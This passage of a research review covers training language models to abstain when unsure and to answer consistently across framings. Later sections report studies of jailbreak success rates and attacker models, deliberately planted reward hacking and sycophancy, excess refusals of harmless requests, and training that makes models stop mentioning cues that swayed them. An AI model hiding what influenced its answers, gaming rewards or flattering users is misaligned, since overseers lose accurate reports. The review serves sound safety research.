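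For the experiments with recorded attempts, Hathidara trained a separate model in each environment. The models' success shows that the same recipe works in several environments, but does not show that confidence learned in one carries over to another. No experiment here tested whether a model that had learned calibration on questions and answers could predict its own failures as an agent.

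## Training models to say they do not know

A model that gives a calibrated confidence level lets the reader decide whether to rely on its answer. If it recommends a drug dose with 60% confidence, a nurse can look the dose up. A model that abstains when unsure has to decide whether to answer at all, so it needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and has to act on that estimate.

### When an answer is worth giving

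How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining only when

p > L/(1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 99% for 100. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Many well-known benchmarks are scored this way. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a random guess on a four-option question then earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

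Rewarding abstention has the same effect as raising the penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) fixes that penalty at 1 point and varies the reward, a, for saying "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is then (1 + a)/2, so a reward of half a point gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 points with no reward.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

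Models mostly don't follow this rule when they are just told the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answer or abstain under penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions ranged from grade-school math to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

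Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. But the models hardly changed how often they abstained either. On HLE, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, the threshold for answering is at least 91%, so the model should have declined most questions. Its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

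When the researchers counted an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence fell below the threshold, all ten models scored better on HLE at high penalties. But none scored above zero, so each would have done at least as well by abstaining from every question. Their confidence was far too high, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Some of the failure to abstain is therefore ordinary overconfidence, and GPT-5-nano is better evidence of a gap between confidence and action than a model whose stated confidence is 94%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found similar behavior in eleven models, which typically abstained from fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

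A model can also abstain often without following the stated threshold for abstaining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state that threshold in the prompt. Moon gave short factual questions to four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of its later training, for twelve versions in total. The prompts used several thresholds, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

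At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Moon also looked for contradictory decisions, in which a model declined a question at a 50% threshold but answered it at 90%. A model with a fixed estimate of its chances would not do this. Without the extra line, these contradictions affected 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for one version.

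The models had trouble applying a threshold even when they didn't have to estimate anything. Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the chance that it was right, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could partly apply the rule when given the probability. But when they had to decide without being given it, with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

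Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

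To test for cause and effect, the team intervened inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its internal states on 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. At full strength, adding it cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. However, the team sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. This weakens the test, because the difference probably contained some of the tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

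They also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. The same prompt had no significant effect on Gemma. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the most effective one. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 got Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time.

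These findings are compatible if confidence mainly affects *which* questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt mainly affects *how many*. A stated penalty or threshold would then be part of the wording, and often have little effect. Gemma showed both effects, since its internal confidence controlled its abstention, but whether it responded to a threshold depended on the paraphrase. The role of confidence is less certain for small models. In Moon's study, the model versions answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

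### Early training and AbstentionBench

The first attempts to train abstention mostly used supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) identifies the training questions a model cannot answer and changes their target responses so that the model learns to express doubt. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) also taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that this kind of training makes models more accurate on the questions they answer but reduces the number they get right overall. Refusals learned this way also tend to follow a template, and a paraphrased question may not trigger them.

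Training for reasoning had the opposite effect. In 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues built AbstentionBench, which tests abstention across 20 datasets. According to Ravikumar, they found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the models had trained on. The average comes from only two pairs of models, but the result is unsurprising because the usual reward gives nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing.

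### Putting the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule above as the reward in reinforcement learning: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong one. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained selectively, declining 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

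Qwen3.5-4B, trained on difficult mathematics problems without a penalty for wrong answers, got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained from 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with no penalty, that is roughly 26 points fewer right answers and 9 points fewer wrong ones. This is a good trade if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a very bad one for homework help.

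Asking a cautious model first, and a less cautious one only if the first abstains, recovers most of the answers lost to abstention. A chain of five such models answered 90.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, but its error rate rose back to almost 10%.

At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on every question. The training method may have contributed to this, along with the 95% confidence threshold that the penalty sets. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every response is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and none is reinforced. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse and proposes a fix similar to RLCR's reward for correctness and calibrated confidence.

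How a reward affects honesty can also depend on how capable the model already is, so the same reward could keep a strong model honest but teach a weaker one to bluff. Suppose bluffing reliably earns a reward of b, while an honest attempt earns r only if it succeeds, which happens with probability p. Honesty then earns more on average when r/b is greater than 1/p. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that, in experiments on logic-programming tasks, models switched from honesty to bluffing when r/b was near 1/p, with p measured before the reward training. A model that succeeds 77% of the time needs a ratio of about 1.3, and one that succeeds 66% of the time needs about 1.5.

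### Whether models learn the rule or one level of caution

Mohamadi and colleagues trained each Reinforced Hesitation model on one penalty, but they also trained a single model on penalties from 0 to 10, stating the current penalty in the prompt. This model abstained more often as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty performed slightly better. The models learned a level of caution but mostly did not learn to adjust it to the penalty.

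Moon found something similar with supervised fine-tuning. After training on decisions about whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold it had not been trained on, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which was not among the four.

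But the learned caution depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%, and training on four thresholds did not prevent this. A model that had learned to decline uncertain questions in general would not have started answering nearly everything when asked to be brief. Qwen2.5-7B did better, scoring higher than always abstaining would at the unfamiliar 75% threshold, though Moon trained it only once.

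### Unfamiliar kinds of unanswerable question

Some questions can't be answered by anyone, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact. Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to recognize such questions. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples adapted from AbstentionBench, covering subjects from mathematics to medicine and ethics. Then they used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On those, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable problems, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for saying "I don't know".

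This reward teaches a different skill from Reinforced Hesitation. On a hard but answerable problem, a wrong guess scores higher than admitting ignorance, so the model learns to notice defective questions rather than to doubt its own ability.

The table shows how often the model said "I don't know" before and after training. Abstain-Test contains the same kinds of question as the training data, and the other two sets are new.

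| Test set | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after | Answerable, before | Answerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% | 68.1% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% | 40.1% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% | 91.4% | not reported | not reported |

Abstention rose by 59 points on familiar kinds of unanswerable questions but by only about 10 on each new set. On Abstain-QA, needless refusals barely rose, so the gain is small but looks real. The gain on SelfAware is harder to interpret, because a model that had become more likely to refuse any question would also have scored higher. SelfAware is also not very far from the training data, because its unanswerable questions are ones nobody can answer, and the researchers' definition of "unanswerable" already included that kind.

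The increase in needless refusals looks small only because the original model already refused 18.8% of the answerable questions in Abstain-Test. The model trained with the full method refused 20.4% of them and got 57.2% right. When the researchers left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model refused only 0.5% of the answerable ones and got 67.5% right. Without the −1 penalty, needless refusals rose to 36.2%, while correct refusals reached 82.4%. In this model, much of the ability to abstain came with a tendency to abstain too often.

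Prompting without training also achieved much of this. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them with an unanswerable question, raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%.

A comparison of existing models is also consistent with limited transfer between kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, August 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,000 questions about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. Models that scored well on one of the first three kinds usually scored well on the other two, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the blacked-out documents had no detectable relationship with scores on the other three. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh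 on documents, while Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents.

Models that abstained more were not reliably better calibrated either. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, but the calibration error on its unqualified answers was 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28%, and its error was slightly lower, at 0.37. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a model that often abstains can still be poorly calibrated when it answers.

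### How many labels transfer requires

Training a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge usually requires checking many of its answers against the truth. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, greatly reduced this work by training in two stages. They first used about 560,000 questions from five datasets to teach the model to predict how often its own sampled answers to a question would agree, which does not require knowing the correct answers. They then adjusted the predictions using 1,000 questions for which they knew how often the model was right.

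On five unfamiliar sets of questions, the method gave Qwen2.5-7B an average AUC of 0.84. Training on the 1,000 labels alone gave 0.77, and training on all 560,000 labels gave only slightly more than the method, 0.86. Agreement was sometimes a poor training signal. On one of the training sets, whose questions require combining several facts, the first stage alone gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and the second stage, which uses the labels, raised it to 0.82.

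The unfamiliar sets were fairly close to the training data, since most of the questions came from Wikipedia and all had free-form answers. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, was a harder test. The two-stage method did better there than training on labels alone, even when that training used all 560,000 labels. This suggests that what the model learned by predicting its own agreement was less tied to a particular format than what it learned from right and wrong answers.

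A small added component reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and outputs a number before the model answers. This does not change what the model says, so someone still has to choose a threshold and apply it from outside, which brings back the problem of calibration on new subjects. Moon adjusted a different confidence signal on one set of trivia questions, then applied an external threshold to it. On a second set, with a threshold of 75%, the results were worse than always abstaining. When the two sets were swapped, the same procedure was merely cautious.

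### Honesty lost in fine-tuning, and its repair

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a model's readiness to admit ignorance, even when the new training has nothing to do with honesty. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, and it began to invent answers to questions it should have declined. They argue that the model could still distinguish the two kinds of question but had stopped expressing the difference. (They call this a loss of honesty. It concerns admitting ignorance, not admitting a lie.)

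Two results support this. Just 60 training steps on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost behavior. A simple linear classifier, trained on the original model's internal states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, also still worked on the fine-tuned model, so the information was still there in much the same form. This doesn't show that the model had ever used that information to decide when to abstain. The unanswerable questions in this test also contained false premises, which a classifier might detect without measuring the limits of the model's knowledge.

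Their repair requires no further training. It has four steps:

1. Using 128 examples of admitting ignorance and 128 of the specialist task, estimate how much each neuron matters to each. Select neurons that matter much more for the first.
2. Find the layers in which fine-tuning changed these neurons most.
3. Reset the selected neurons in those layers to their values before fine-tuning.
4. Adjust the reset neurons slightly, because the rest of the network has changed around them.

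The repair changes about 20% of the model's parameters. On five tests, the average gap between how often the model refused unanswerable questions and how often it refused answerable ones rose from 31 to 43 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%. Retraining the model on examples of admitting ignorance produced a gap of only 33 points and reduced accuracy to 27.05%.

The choice of neurons explains only part of the improvement. When the team reset randomly chosen neurons and then made the same kind of adjustment, the gap still rose to 36 points. The repair narrowed the gap on the false-premise questions from 23 to 18 points, so the model became worse at limiting its refusals to the questions it should refuse.

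## Training consistent answers across framings

Calibration and abstention training score a model's answers one at a time, which misses some failures. Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord may keep her deposit and says she thinks he may not. The model agrees. Her landlord then asks the same question and says he thinks he may, and the model agrees with him too. Either answer could be right, but not both, and only someone who saw them together would notice. Researchers call this tendency to shift answers toward the user's opinion sycophancy.

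Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many familiar failures, including the reversal curse and confident mistakes, are failures of consistency. Developers specify how a model should respond to each prompt separately, so nothing in training directly requires the answers to fit together. Pres and colleagues propose training for this fit, which they call self-consistency.

Pres and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that training a model on some consistency relations may lead it to respect others. They draw an analogy with instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of instructions being followed, and the model learns to follow instructions in general, including kinds the examples didn't cover. If they are right, coherence would be a general disposition in a strong sense. But this is a conjecture, and their paper, which argues for a research program,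 doesn't test it.

### The consistency function

The proposal rests on a consistency function, φ, which scores a group of prompts and answers together. In its simplest form it uses two relations, R between the prompts and S between the answers:

φ = −1 if R holds and S does not, and φ = 0 otherwise

For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same thing. The tenant's and landlord's prompts satisfy R, but the answers contradict each other, so S fails and φ is −1. If the landlord had asked about the weather instead, R would fail and φ would be 0 whatever the model answered.

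Other choices of R and S cover paraphrased questions, contradictory facts and bias against groups of users. A variant compares a model's descriptions of itself with its behavior, and calibration is one example of this.

One objection is that this only moves the difficulty to writing down the right relations. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, so existing models can do much of the judging. The relations still need to be chosen carefully, as their rule for facts shows. It requires that when two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them contradict each other too. Taken literally, this penalizes a model for calling both "the last bus leaves at eleven" and "the last bus leaves at half past eleven" false, even though both are false if the last bus leaves at ten.

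A more serious problem is that φ ignores the truth. A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore add φ to an ordinary training objective:

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

The number λ sets how much weight consistency gets. They accept that a model might still avoid contradiction by becoming uselessly cautious. They also worry that pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable internal picture of itself, which might help it recognize when someone is testing it. They answer that a model should be easier to oversee if its descriptions of itself match its conduct.

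### Ignoring a hint

The best-studied method of this kind predates the proposal. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to answer as if a misleading hint weren't there. Bias-augmented consistency training has three steps:

1. Ask the model a neutral question and save its reasoning and answer, right or wrong.
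2. Add a cue to the question that favors one of the options, chosen at random, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

This method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. The random choice in step 2 matters because if the cue always favored a wrong option, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the user's opinion would still affect its answers.

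Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated model. They trained it on 10,000 cued questions, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The only cue in training was a user suggesting an answer. They then tested the model on new sets of questions with nine kinds of cue. They measured how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favored it, minus how often it chose that answer with no cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measured how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own answers to questions without cues.

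| Cue | Before | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black squares that mark the answers in examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples of bets judged by how they turned out | 34% | 33% | 25% |
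| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |

On new questions with the trained cue, the effect fell by 86%. For the other eight cues, it fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. So the training carried over to other cues, some of which, like the black squares, look nothing like a user's opinion, but the average drop was less than half the drop for the trained cue.

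The most informative result is in the bottom row, where the model judges which of two responses is better. Its verdict shouldn't depend on which response comes first, which is a consistency relation of the sort Pres and colleagues describe, but the training improved this no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. If they are right, the model learned a useful and fairly broad habit of disregarding certain kinds of suggestive text, but not a general habit of giving the same question the same answer.

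Variety in the training data helped, as it did for the invented fact about baking temperatures. The training prompts expressed the user's suggestion in 64 paraphrases and placed it at different points in the prompt. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording, the average reduction in bias for untrained cues was only 20%. Training only on answers without written reasoning also reduced bias in written reasoning, by 30% for untrained cues.

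Some of the improvement came in cases that a human checker would probably miss. In 27.2% of its responses to MMLU questions, the original model gave a logically valid argument for the answer that the cue favored. Training reduced this to 15.1%.

### Training the answer or the activations

A year and a half later, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with one that trains the model's activations, the numbers it computes at every layer as it reads a prompt. Activation consistency training records these numbers while the original model reads the neutral prompt, then trains the model to produce nearly the same numbers when the cue is present. It compares activations only on the text that the two prompts share at the end, and it never uses the model's answers.

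A preliminary test showed why this might work. Irpan and colleagues copied activations from a neutral prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the same prompt with a user's suggestion added. The model resisted the suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

The two methods, training on answers and training on activations, were tested on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reduced sycophancy on new questions by about the same amount, and neither lowered accuracy on questions without a cue. Their results differed on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on answers and 38.1% after training on activations. But the model trained on answers responded to only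 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on activations. As with abstention, some of the gain against jailbreaks came from refusing too much.

The methods also seem to have worked in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers made the answers to neutral and cued prompts more alike but their activations less alike, so a model can answer consistently without processing the two framings in the same way.

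*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on saved answers teaches a model too much about their surface form. Its method is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes its own answer to the cued question at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the neutral question, assigns a probability to each fragment of that answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the fragments that the copy rates as more probable.

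Across three models, 15.4% of answers followed a user's wrong suggestion before training, compared with 11.2% after training on saved answers and 8.1% after on-policy training. The test questions were new but had the same format and kind of cue as the training questions, so these figures show transfer only to similar questions.

Han and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to break each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of unfamiliar harmful requests against two Qwen models trained on saved answers, and on 0% and 1% when those models were trained on-policy. In a separate test, they taught models to volunteer safety information, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, by giving the frozen copy a reminder that the model itself didn't see. On safety topics absent from training, on-policy training did better than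 saved answers in two of three models and equally well in the third.

In the sycophancy experiment, training on saved answers also lowered one model's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about 7. Irpan and colleagues had found no such drop from sycophancy training, so it seems to depend on the model or the details of training.

### From one kind of inconsistency to another

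If models learned consistency as a general disposition, training against one kind of inconsistency should reduce others, or at least not worsen them. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B and found that bias-augmented consistency training on jailbreaks alone also reduced sycophancy. This is encouraging because the two problems are fairly different.

In another case, Gemma produced text resembling distress when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Training it to respond as calmly as it would without the rejections eliminated this, but made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues explain that staying calm and continuing to help is appropriate with a frustrating user but not with a dangerous request. They conclude that transfer depends on which correction a model learns. A model that had learned to treat every prompt like its neutral version would have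 refused jailbreaks at least as often as before.

These comparisons used the interventions that had worked best on their own problems, so they don't show how common either kind of transfer is.

### Political consistency

The widest transfer reported for this kind of training comes from a study of political bias. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of topics from opposing political sides, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 responded to a request to criticize Christianity with a long list of harms. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as such and offered criticisms of particular laws and movements instead. Neither response states a political view, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

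They scored each model on sentiment consistency, which measures whether the tone and framing of the two responses match, and on helpfulness consistency, which measures whether the model gives both sides substantial help. Either score is easy to game alone. A model can match tone and framing by hedging every answer, which makes it useless, and it can help both sides by writing propaganda that favors whichever side the user is on.

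Phan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B for sentiment and helpfulness consistency at once, with about 500 prompts for each. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

Three further tests used material unlike the training data:

- On a separate set of paired political requests, the share of pairs that the model treated evenly rose from 82% to 98%. GPT-5.5 scored 90%. This test resembles the helpfulness measure but uses quite different wording.
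- In forced choices between outcomes for different groups of people, the untrained model implicitly valued the lives of every non-white group below those of white people. Training moved all of these groups much closer to equality. The distance from equal valuation also shrank for political orientations, religions and public figures, with reductions ranging from 24% to 67% across the four categories.
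- When the model chose between US policy proposals, its preferences became more centrist.

The result on the value of lives is striking because the model wasn't trained to make such choices. It may have learned to treat groups alike, or it may have learned to move toward the middle on anything political. Both would produce much the same results in all three tests, so the tests can't distinguish between them. Phan and colleagues also point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't always the consensus.

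The training also differs from what Pres and colleagues propose, because the reward never compares two of the model's own answers. For each topic, Phan and colleagues generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning response in advance. A judging model placed each new response on a scale between them. The reward was highest at the midpoint and was multiplied by a helpfulness score. The model learned to meet a fixed standard on each topic separately, and became more consistent as a result. If the sample responses were lopsided, the model would have learned to treat slanted answers as balanced. The result is therefore good evidence that even-handedness can spread within politics, but weak evidence that training on relations between answers works.

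### How consistency can entrench a flaw

Bias-augmented consistency training assumes the model behaves well when the prompt is neutral. Irpan and colleagues warned that if it doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they kept only requests the model had originally refused. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when the assumption fails.

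They built 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. There were four flaws:

- Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, such as writing code that only passes the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment: broad bad behavior that follows narrow training, here on things like reckless financial advice.
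- Sycophancy: confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- Spurious correlations: relying on an accidental pattern, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of these have the model generate new training examples for itself, for instance by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft. The other two are training on answers and training on activations, as in Irpan and colleagues' comparison. For those two, the average changes in how often the flaw appeared, in percentage points, were:

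| Flaw | Training on answers | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy after training on answers was not statistically significant. Across the methods, however, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%. The same procedure had made GPT-3.5 less sycophantic, but it tended to make these models more sycophantic.

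The difference comes from the target answers. A normal model usually answers a neutral question without flattery, so training it to give the same answer to the cued version removes the flattery there. The sycophantic models' answers to neutral prompts often already contained the flaw, so the training copied it.

Methods that select among a model's own answers can also reinforce its flaws, because agreement favors whatever is already common and stable, whether or not it is good. Suppose a method trains the model on whichever answer wins a majority of three samples. A flaw that appears in 80% of samples wins about 90% of these votes (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so training makes it more common, while a flaw that appears in 30% of samples wins only about 22% and becomes rarer.

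Africa and Mani prove a related result for methods that choose the highest-scoring of several answers. Choosing from more answers makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it.

In the experiments, this mattered less than the theory suggests. Scores and flaws were mostly only weakly related, and training on a single sample with no selection reduced reward hacking about as well as training with selection. Africa and Mani also trained models on their own most likely answers, which lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Training on revised drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. They conclude that retraining a model on its own output is enough to weaken a fragile flaw, and that selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy. The first conclusion can't fully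 explain the drop in reward hacking, since 7.1 points is far less than the 50 or so in the table.

They attribute the pattern to how stable each flaw is. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model generated training answers to the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This support is indirect because it comes from comparing two models rather than one model under several framings.

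The danger may be smaller for models that people use. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but fell by 0.2 points in versions that had also been trained to follow instructions. Size may matter too. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew and emergent misalignment disappeared, though Africa and Mani ran each of these experiments only once. They also planted all of the flaws themselves, so flaws that arise in ordinary training might respond differently.

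### When the model stops mentioning the hint

Even when bias-augmented consistency training works as intended, it may also teach a model to hide a cue's influence. The model is trained to reproduce a saved response to a version of the question without the cue, so that response never mentions one. This penalizes any remark such as "the user seems to prefer B", even if the cue still sometimes sways the model's answers.

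Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that training on saved answers can make models less likely to refer to a cue that changed their answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, on fairly easy questions, then tested them with that cue and five others on very hard expert questions. When adding a cue switched a model's answer to the one the cue favored, they checked whether the response referred to the cue at all. Training on saved answers substantially reduced the rate of such references in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the untrained ones. Training on neutral prompts alone, as a control, did not.

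So training the models to be consistent made them less open about what had influenced them, even when the influence was a cue that the training never used. Chua and colleagues could hardly have detected this, because even before training, GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggestion in only 4% of the cases they checked.

The remedy that Imran and colleagues propose, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. A simple check records whether each response chose the option that the cue favors. Each response to the cued prompt then earns

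reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of cued responses that chose the option the cue favors, p₀ is the share of neutral responses that chose it, and T is 1 if the response being scored chose it and 0 if not. Suppose p is 40% and p₀ is 5%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. When p equals p₀, every reward is zero, so the reward stops changing how often the model chooses that option. The reward doesn't depend directly on what the model writes in its reasoning, so mentioning the cue isn't directly penalized.

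Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than training on saved answers did. For untrained cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching lowered the average influence in GPT-OSS. Training on saved answers failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn. This was the only one of the six cues that involved more than one turn.

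Rate matching also mostly preserved the models' openness about cues. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue in either model, and in GPT-OSS it increased them on average, but it reduced GPT-OSS's mentions of the trained cue. Imran and colleagues note that if mentioning a cue and following it nearly always occur together in the sampled responses, penalizing one will also penalize the other.

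The method needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for training on saved answers, but it had to generate more than 16,000 responses to them. The count of mentions was also generous, because it included oblique references that a reader might overlook. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning the cue, but they did not test this.

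## Training coherent beliefs and accurate self-description

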